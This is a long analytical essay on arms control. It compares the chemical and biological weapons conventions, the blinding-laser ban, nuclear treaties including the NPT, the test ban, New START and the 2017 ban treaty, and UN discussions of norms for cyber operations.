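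Gas had lost much of its appeal to the superpowers. Wind could blow it back, trained troops had masks and suits, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter attack. They also had to guard ageing stockpiles, about 40,000 tonnes of agent in Russia and 28,000 tonnes in the United States. Together these made up more than nine-tenths of what all members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared. In 1990 the two countries had agreed to destroy most of their stockpiles. Russia's main difficulty was paying for the destruction. It ratified the convention in November 1997, and Western governments later covered part of the cost.

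The United States also wanted to stop chemical weapons from spreading. Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter of the convention warned during the Senate debate that Syria, Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea would have "free rein" without it. All except North Korea later joined.

The American chemical industry's trade association advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, helped to test inspection methods at real plants and lobbied for ratification, even though the treaty would open chemical plants to foreign inspectors. Firms had a commercial reason to want the United States to join, since members must restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members.

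The promise to destroy the weapons required little of the United States, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The argument in Washington came to be mainly about the inspections, which required much more.

### The Senate's conditions

President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote until April 1997, five days before it took effect. Approval was still uncertain on the eve of the vote, when Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, complained of "immense pressure" from the Clinton administration and thought opponents were arguing their case effectively. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. All 45 Democrats voted for it, while Republicans split 29 to 26, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*.

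Months of bargaining had produced 33 proposed conditions, of which the negotiators agreed on 28. The Senate struck out the other five, including one that would have delayed American ratification until Russia ratified. The resolution that the U.S. Senate (1997) passed includes these conditions:

- If a site's owner refuses consent, the government must get a warrant. A challenge inspection needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
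- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- American forces may use riot control agents, such as tear gas, even against combatants, in some peacekeeping missions and in wars to which the United States is not a party.
- The United States will pay the OPCW no more than $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress approves more.

The rule on samples probably weakens verification the most, because other members must rely on laboratories in the country under inspection. If every member adopted the same rule, independent analysis abroad would stop.

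The resolution also records the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance, but the Senate approved the convention anyway. If senators had thought chemical weapons essential, they would presumably have demanded more certainty that rivals were giving them up too.

Like the Ottawa treaty, the convention forbids reservations to its articles. The Senate objected to this, but approved the convention with conditions that bind the president under American law. So a ban on reservations does not by itself keep the United States out of a treaty. But such conditions work best for procedures such as warrants, and could hardly have exempted a whole class of mines from the Ottawa treaty.

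### Declared stocks, hidden stocks and continued use

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that members had now destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons declared since 1997. Russia had finished in 2017. Both countries, and Libya, had missed an extended deadline of April 2012, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Other members tolerated the delay because they could see that destruction was under way. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a graduated approach to such cases, from informal clarification to technical help, with referral to the UN for grave ones.

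Syria shows the limits of checking declared stocks. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed many hundreds of people near Damascus. By the next year the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave inspectors access. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions.

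As late as September 2024, the OPCW still said that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. But it had no access to the hidden weapons and could not force Assad to reveal them. In the UN Security Council, Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry that was identifying who had carried out the attacks.

Russia is the major power facing the most serious accusations. Britain holds it responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman. In November 2026, Britain told the OPCW's members that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* relied on a new Ukrainian report whose methods the OPCW's staff had judged sound. Russia denies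 the accusations. Britain also asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, which it had not yet done.

### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where five of the six major powers have a veto.

The United States had already given up biological weapons when it accepted this arrangement. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 and toxins in 1970, and supported a British proposal for an international ban. Germs act slowly, spread unpredictably and can infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and it had little to gain from showing poorer countries that a cheaper weapon worked. Because it had disarmed unilaterally, it lost nothing by signing an unverified treaty that might restrain others. The Soviet Union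 had long resisted foreign inspectors, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but the government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but these ended within a few years in disputes over access. Some former Soviet weapons scientists have said they assumed that the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

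### The rejected protocol and the present talks

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, as Whitehair and Brugger report. The chairman's draft provided for declarations, visits and challenge investigations. Its supporters wanted a government considering a secret programme to be less confident of hiding it, though they did not expect to catch every violator.

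On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported the draft as the basis for a final text, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). The United States rejected it the next day. Its negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the protocol would not help verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. Two weeks earlier, a State Department official, Lacey (2001), had told Congress that the convention was "inherently difficult to verify" and that detecting cheating depended on national intelligence.

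Mahley's two objections, that the inspections were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of agent and large plants, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a single vial, so inspectors would have to look much more closely for biological weapons. Biotechnology is also more widely integrated than chemical weapons technology, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, so a close look would reveal more. American drug companies, unlike chemical manufacturers, were hostile to the visits.

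The US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001, press reports revealed that its agencies had built a small germ production plant from commercial parts to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Officials called the work defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

The United States was probably not the only obstacle to the protocol. Some other governments were refusing to agree to a text unless it loosened export controls.

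Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they created a working group. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would set up one mechanism to review developments in science and another to support international cooperation. It would also list topics for later discussions on verification, but it would not create inspections. Delegates still disagreed about sanctions and other issues.

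Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The working group's mandate ends with its December 2026 session, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026) lists for 7–11 December.

### Why the Pentagon gave up blinding lasers

A laser can burn a person's retina from hundreds of metres away. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes how the ICRC, for which she worked, tried to change their minds. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At one meeting, the experts studied how blindness affects wounded soldiers, because opponents of a ban argued that blinding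 a man was better than killing him.

By January 1995, 25 countries supported a new CCW protocol. Only the United States opposed any such protocol, and its opposition alone could have blocked it.

That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair. Its brochure listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy its own rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, which could blind people up to a kilometre away. These products showed skeptical governments that the weapons were real and would spread quickly.

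The Pentagon was already divided over blinding lasers. In January 1995 it sent three experimental lasers to Somalia, where the American commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to use them to dazzle people, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the government approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the Army's laser, as Human Rights Watch noted. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support a treaty against them. On 5 October, the day negotiators settled the protocol's text, the Army received orders to stop the programme.

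The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". This is believable, because American soldiers were as vulnerable to cheap blinding rifles as anyone. The campaign probably forced the review and affected its timing. But Perry's policy protected lasers for aiming weapons and measuring distances, which mattered far more to the Pentagon than blinding lasers.

### How narrow the laser ban is

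The protocol, adopted on 13 October 1995, closely follows Perry's wording. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. The ICRC pressed for that clarification because France had understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army keep a blinding laser by giving it a second function.

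Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that members consult one another about problems, but this was dropped for lack of time, leaving the protocol with no compliance procedure. The protocol permits dazzlers, which blind temporarily, and accidental blinding by lasers used for other purposes, including against optical equipment. Lasers that kill are also legal, an oddity that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* discusses.

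The line between dazzling and blinding is not firm because, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. Three years after Perry's announcement, Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions U.S. Laser Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be adapting others into dazzlers. The United States did not formally join the protocol until 2009, though it had promised to follow it from the start.

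### A precedent for autonomous weapons?

Campaigners often cite the laser protocol because it banned a weapon before armies had fielded it in significant numbers. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the protocol as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the organization said did not yet exist.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, argues that armies were already using autonomous weapons and found them uniquely effective, for example where human reactions are too slow. She combined her own study of past bans with Watts's to list twelve conditions that favour a ban, including a clear scope, available substitutes and identifiable violations. Of these, only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, while blinding lasers met many more. Governments knew exactly what they were giving up,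 and dazzlers could often do the same job.

These conditions can change quickly, however. In January 1995 the United States, the government whose support mattered most, opposed a laser protocol, but nine months later it was helping to write one. Crootof's strongest point is that the Pentagon could ban blinding lasers and keep nearly everything else it did with lasers, whereas a ban on all autonomous weapons would cover many different systems and tasks.

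The protocol is a better precedent for a narrow rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people. Negotiators would still have to define the forbidden design, and outsiders can't easily tell what a weapon's software will do by looking at the weapon. The timing is also less favourable than it was for lasers, because some of the governments now discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva already rely on them.

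### What membership secured

All three bans came from forums in which the major powers had a veto, but the veto does not explain how strict the rules were. The same CCW review conference that banned blinding lasers also produced the much looser mine protocol. Military usefulness is a better explanation for the difference, since armies had plans for using mines and could do without blinding lasers. The major powers accepted the chemical weapons convention, which has inspections, and the biological weapons convention, which does not, so inspections were not decisive either.

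A weapon that is nearly useless against a well-equipped army can still be useful to some governments. Assad's forces used gas on towns where civilians had no masks, and Soviet planners saw a use for biological weapons that Nixon's advisers did not. These incentives remained after states joined a ban, and the powers with the least use for the weapons found it easiest to comply.

Membership did give other states a right to inspect and a place to take their accusations. It also gave Syria's new government an organisation with the expertise to help it find and destroy Assad's weapons. Late payments by members, especially the United States, now threaten that work.

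The penalties for breaking the rules have been mild. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW in 2021. On 24 November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Russia remains a member and can still demand a challenge inspection, like any other member.

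## Nuclear weapons: limits the major powers accepted and bans they refused

The major powers gave up chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers partly because they had other ways to fight. By contrast, none of the six is willing to give up its nuclear weapons, but they have accepted several treaties that limit what they or others may do with these weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and requires all other members to renounce them. The test ban applies the same rule to every member. The treaties between Washington and Moscow set equal ceilings for two roughly equal arsenals, and the 2017 ban prohibits every member from having nuclear weapons. These agreements all cover the same weapon, so its usefulness alone cannot explain why the same governments accepted some and refused others.

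### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, allows states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their arsenals. These nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline.

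The Non-Proliferation Treaty strongly favored the five recognized nuclear powers. They kept their weapons and made it harder for other states to acquire them. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to stop West Germany from getting the bomb. The five also avoided most inspections, because they open only the civilian sites they choose. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the other states could tolerate intensive inspections because nuclear technology has few other uses.

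France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would not sign but would behave as if it had joined. China denounced the treaty as a device to protect the superpowers' monopoly. They joined after the Cold War had ended and inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. The treaty let both countries keep all their warheads, which made joining easier. But the text had not changed since 1968, so this does not explain why they joined when they did.

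India first tested a device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, so it can join the treaty only by disarming. It has always called the treaty discriminatory. It has particular reason to resent the cut-off date because China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in 1964 and so may keep its weapons. Pakistan will not disarm while India is armed, and offered in the 1980s to join if India did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and says there must be peace in its region before it joins.

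India's complaint about the treaty is accurate, but it doesn't fully explain India's policy. India has refused to join the 2017 ban too, even though that treaty treats all its members alike. India also has less to gain from the NPT than it once did, because in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their rule against supplying countries that do not accept full inspections. The exemption gave India much of the NPT's commercial benefit while it kept its weapons.

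### The failed review of May 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they decide by consensus. Their latest conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward because he could see it lacked consensus.

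The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international safeguards. Iran itself, however, had not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*.

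By then the draft required little of the five nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* lists passages that negotiators had removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals, language on no first use and a reference to a successor to New START, the expired US-Russian treaty. The United States said in its closing statement that the NPT was the non-proliferation treaty, "not the nuclear disarmament treaty", according to a hostile commentary in InDepthNews. Article VI counts against that reading, because the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the article obliges states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion.

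The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, and the treaty had remained in force after two similar failures. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia did so over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Because all 191 parties must approve the document, a current war can easily prevent agreement. The more serious risk is that members without nuclear weapons will decide the bargain is no longer worth keeping. So far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003.

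### The test ban and its 44 keys

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty sets the same terms for every state but favors those that have tested a great deal, because they already have the data. Writing for the European Leadership Network, China's former chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, counts 1,032 American tests, 210 French ones, and 45 each for Britain and China.

According to CGTN's *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*, the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect are those that took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The list included India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, Russia and China had wanted this because they did not want to stop testing while those three remained free to continue. India resented being on the list because it had demanded a timetable for disarmament and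 had already said that it would not sign. When the General Assembly adopted the treaty, only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998.

The United States signed first and then became one of the main obstacles. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes how this happened. For two years Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings. In 1999 the Democrats threatened to hold up other business unless the treaty reached the floor. The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, knew he had the votes to defeat it, so he offered a vote within days, with 18 hours of debate and one amendment for each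 party. The Democrats reluctantly accepted, then spent a week trying to postpone the vote.

Senators argued mainly about two questions. One was whether the United States could detect very small Russian tests. Clinton's officials conceded that it might miss some, but said such small tests had no military significance. The other was whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, said confidence in them would inevitably decline. The directors of the three weapons laboratories said the country was entering "uncharted waters". But they supported the treaty as long as Congress fully funded their programme for maintaining warheads without tests and adopted Clinton's six safeguards. One safeguard was that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical type of warhead.

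On 13 October 1999 the test ban treaty got 48 votes in the US Senate, 19 short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republicans supported it. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, blames partisanship and the supporters' own miscalculations more than the treaty's contents. He campaigned for the treaty, but the record partly supports his view. In 1997, under the same majority leader, senators had spent months agreeing on 28 conditions for the chemical weapons convention. The rules of the 1999 vote made such bargaining almost impossible. The day before the vote, 62 senators said they would rather delay it.

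Still, no president has put the treaty to a vote in the 27 years since, though Barack Obama said he wanted to. The rushed procedure helps explain the size of the defeat, but it is a weaker explanation for such a long refusal. Congress meant to keep nuclear weapons, unlike chemical weapons, so any doubt about their reliability was a strong argument against the treaty. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it has kept the right to resume.

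China's officials have long said that they would ratify. Two weeks after the Senate vote, Sha told the official China Daily that ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would make it easier, The Independent reported. In his later article he wrote more firmly that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified. This may be true, but China risks little by making the promise while the Senate shows no sign of approving the treaty. In its 1996 declaration, China also spoke of keeping its own weapons reliable, and with a short test record and a growing arsenal it may value the option to test more than Sha suggests.

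When Russia revoked its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, President Vladimir Putin said Russia should mirror the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The revocation changed little in law because the treaty was not in force. But it suggests that Moscow had come to see ratifying before the United States as a concession that had gained it nothing.

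In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing, which they deny, and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that oversees the treaty, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This would answer each country's complaint about the others, but six of the 44 required ratifications would still be missing.

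### New START and the arithmetic of three

Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States and Russia, have ever negotiated limits on their own arsenals. The two countries signed their last treaty, New START, in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. New START therefore allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept covered to hide their design. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other when weapons moved.

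Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would respect the numerical limits. He argued that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its NATO allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine, and he accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. His argument is close to the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The suspension was also a convenient way to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, and the public record cannot show which motive mattered more.

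New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. The parties had already used the single five-year extension the treaty allowed. According to a Reuters report carried by Fakti.bg, Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, for example by building up missile defences. Trump first called the idea good, then decided he wanted a new treaty that included China. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", as quoted in IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026).

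China refuses three-way talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and China wants them to make substantial cuts first, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

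The numbers make it hard to find terms that all three would accept:

- A freeze at present levels would fix China at about an eighth of either rival's stock.
- Equal percentage cuts would preserve the same ratio.
- A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads would let China more than double its arsenal.
- A common ceiling at China's present level would make the other two scrap nearly nine-tenths of theirs.

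China's nuclear build-up may eventually make an arms control deal easier, as the Soviet build-up did before SALT I, but for now it gives China a reason to wait.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to unequal limits. In 1922 Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. In exchange, those two countries agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A comparable offer to China would probably have to include limits on American missile defence. In May 2025 China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, for upsetting the balance between attack and defence, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*.

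The United States thinks it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, so it considers equality with each of them separately inadequate. Russia wants French and British weapons counted too. India is concerned about China's weapons, and Pakistan about India's. Perkovich adds, more cynically, that recent American administrations have proposed terms they knew China would reject, because the offer helped win money from Congress for new weapons. That is hard to prove, but by demanding China's participation, the United States lost a chance to keep limits on Russia for at least a year.

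No successor exists. American officials met Russian and Chinese counterparts separately in Geneva in February 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but gave no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations in December, and that the five NPT nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

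### The ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another state's. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it at a UN conference that every nuclear-armed state boycotted. A nuclear-armed state can disarm before joining, or join with a plan to destroy its weapons by a deadline, which members later set at ten years. The treaty leaves members to designate the authority that will verify the destruction (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). A nuclear-armed government would therefore have to accept the principle of disarmament before it knew much about how anyone would verify that its rivals had disarmed.

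The nuclear powers object to the goal itself, at least under present conditions. In a January 2022 declaration, printed in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*, the five NPT nuclear powers said that their weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. The argument is that no government will attack a country that can destroy it in reply, and that this has kept the great powers from fighting one another directly since 1945. On this view, a state that disarms while its rivals do not exposes itself and any allies it protects. Even if every state agreed to disarm, each would still have to fear that a rival had hidden a few bombs.

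In a declaration of March 2025, reported in MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025), the ban treaty's members replied that deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk, which threatens everyone's survival. That includes people in countries that have no nuclear weapons and never agreed to the risk.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 cannot settle this dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence leaves a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be about 45 percent, so the record is compatible with either a very safe system or moderate luck. The supporters' argument shows that relying on deterrence forever is dangerous. It is a much weaker reason for one government to disarm before its rivals, which is the decision each nuclear power faces under the treaty.

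All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, which closed on 4 December 2026. The 75 parties called deterrence a mistaken idea and urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, according to Jiji Press's Japanese news report *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. Japan and the NATO countries did not even send observers, although Germany and Norway had observed the treaty's first two meetings.

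The practical results concerned the victims of nuclear testing. Members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with governments and organisations offering help, but put off creating a trust fund, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers too. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans, and France had widened its compensation law. The timing suggests she may be right, but neither step brings either country closer to disarming.

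### The price of including powerful states

The NPT shows that major powers will join a treaty on a weapon they consider essential if it lets them keep the weapon. The other members must then accept a rule that does not apply to those powers. At Oslo in 1997, the states negotiating the landmine ban refused to make a much smaller concession, a temporary exception for Korea. The NPT's supporters can defend its unequal terms by arguing that equal ones would have kept out the states whose cooperation was needed to stop the bomb from spreading.

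India missed the cut-off for the treaty's privileges, so it has more reason to resent the treaty than a country that never wanted a bomb. Moving the cut-off date to admit India would reward it for building a bomb and might encourage other countries to do the same.

Equal terms can also cause difficulty, because they can require much more of some states than of others. Almost all members of the 2017 ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the new treaty is therefore shallow for them, but it would be deeper for the nuclear powers than any other arms treaty.

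The test ban's negotiators also tried to protect the major powers by ensuring that none would be bound while a rival stayed free. Requiring all 44 states to ratify let any one of them stop the treaty from taking effect. If 50 ratifications had been enough, as they were for the 2017 ban, the test ban could have taken effect by about 2000, when China's foreign ministry counted 52. It would not have bound the United States or China, but its members could have demanded on-site inspections of one another, which they cannot do until the treaty is in force.

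The delay has done less harm than it might seem. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, and Floyd says they can detect even a fairly small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. States carried out more than 2,000 tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty does not explain all of this decline, because Russia, the United States and Britain had stopped testing by the end of 1992. But only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998, even though the ban has never been in force.

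## Cyber operations: voluntary norms, two cybercrime treaties and no weapons treaty

In a cyber operation, a state enters another country's computers to spy on them, change their data or stop them working. The victim can fail to notice for years, whereas monitoring stations can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent because it shakes the ground. No treaty limits what states may do in cyber operations, but governments have discussed limits at the United Nations since 1998 and have agreed on voluntary norms, which are standards of conduct that states endorse without being legally bound by them.

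### Two vocabularies

Russia raised the subject first. In September 1998 its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the effects of information weapons might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. That December the General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution without a vote. The resolution imposed no restrictions, but it asked governments for their views, including on whether new principles were needed. The United States was then far ahead in military computing, so Russia had something to gain from limits.

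In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct. States would promise not to use networks for hostile acts or spread "information weapons", and to cooperate in curbing information that incites extremism or separatism or undermines other countries' political and social stability. A revised version of January 2015, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also sponsored, dropped the mention of information weapons but kept passages on extremism and stability. Both codes would have been voluntary, although Russia and China later insisted on binding law.

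The codes reflect a disagreement about what needs protecting. Russia and China speak of "information security", which covers content that a government finds threatening as well as the networks that carry it. The United States and its allies speak of "cybersecurity", which means protecting networks, devices and data from intruders. If an exile posts a video calling for protests at home, the government may consider its information security under attack, even though nobody has broken into a computer. Western governments feared that a treaty based on information security would give censorship a basis in international law.

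UN documents avoid both terms and refer to the security "of and in the use of" information and communications technologies (ICTs), a phrase each side can interpret in its own way. States other than Russia and China also worry about content. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which every participating state accepted, records concern about covert information campaigns meant to destabilise other countries.

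### Existing law or a new treaty

The American position has changed little since 2012, when Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, said that existing international law applies in cyberspace. On this view, the UN Charter limits the use of force whether by computer or by missile, the laws of war protect civilians from both, and voluntary norms add guidance for peacetime. A new treaty would take years to negotiate, and nobody could verify compliance. Israel went further in July 2025, saying there was "currently no need for any new legally binding instruments", according to the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025).

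In the same collection, Russia called the "automatic and unconditional" application of existing law unacceptable. It asked for a universal convention, for which it and several partners had presented a concept in April 2023. Eleven states, including Russia, China and Iran, jointly complained that the UN talks focused too much on carrying out voluntary rules and too little on developing binding ones. Cuba said that applying the laws of war to cyberspace would mean tacitly accepting armed conflict there.

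Cuba's argument is weak because the laws of war also govern shelling, and nobody takes that as approval of shelling. Russia cites the new UN cybercrime treaty as proof that existing law has gaps, but that treaty deals with criminals and evidence and barely addresses whether the UN Charter covers an attack by a state.

A better argument for new law is that existing law is vague about operations that fall short of an armed attack, as nearly all cyber operations do. Existing law also leaves the victim to decide who was responsible and how to retaliate, which favours countries with the best intelligence services. Relying on it therefore suits the United States, which would keep its cyber forces, some of the strongest in the world. Russia risks little by making its proposal as long as the United States refuses it, and neither government has had to say which of its own capabilities it would give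 up.

### The eleven norms

The UN gave the subject to small groups of governmental experts. The first group failed to agree in 2005, but later groups issued reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015. The 2013 group accepted that international law applies to cyberspace, and the 2015 group, with experts from 20 countries, agreed on eleven norms. All of the six major powers except India took part in the 2015 group.

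Under most of the norms, states should cooperate, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, report software flaws responsibly, keep supply chains secure, and weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone. Under another, they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts. Only two plainly identify what a state should not attack. A state should not harm another country's computer emergency teams, and, under norm (f), it should not conduct or support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public.

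The quoted words weaken norm (f) considerably, because a state that believes its operation is lawful can carry it out without breaching the norm. The 2025 report states that norms are not meant to prohibit action that is otherwise consistent with international law.

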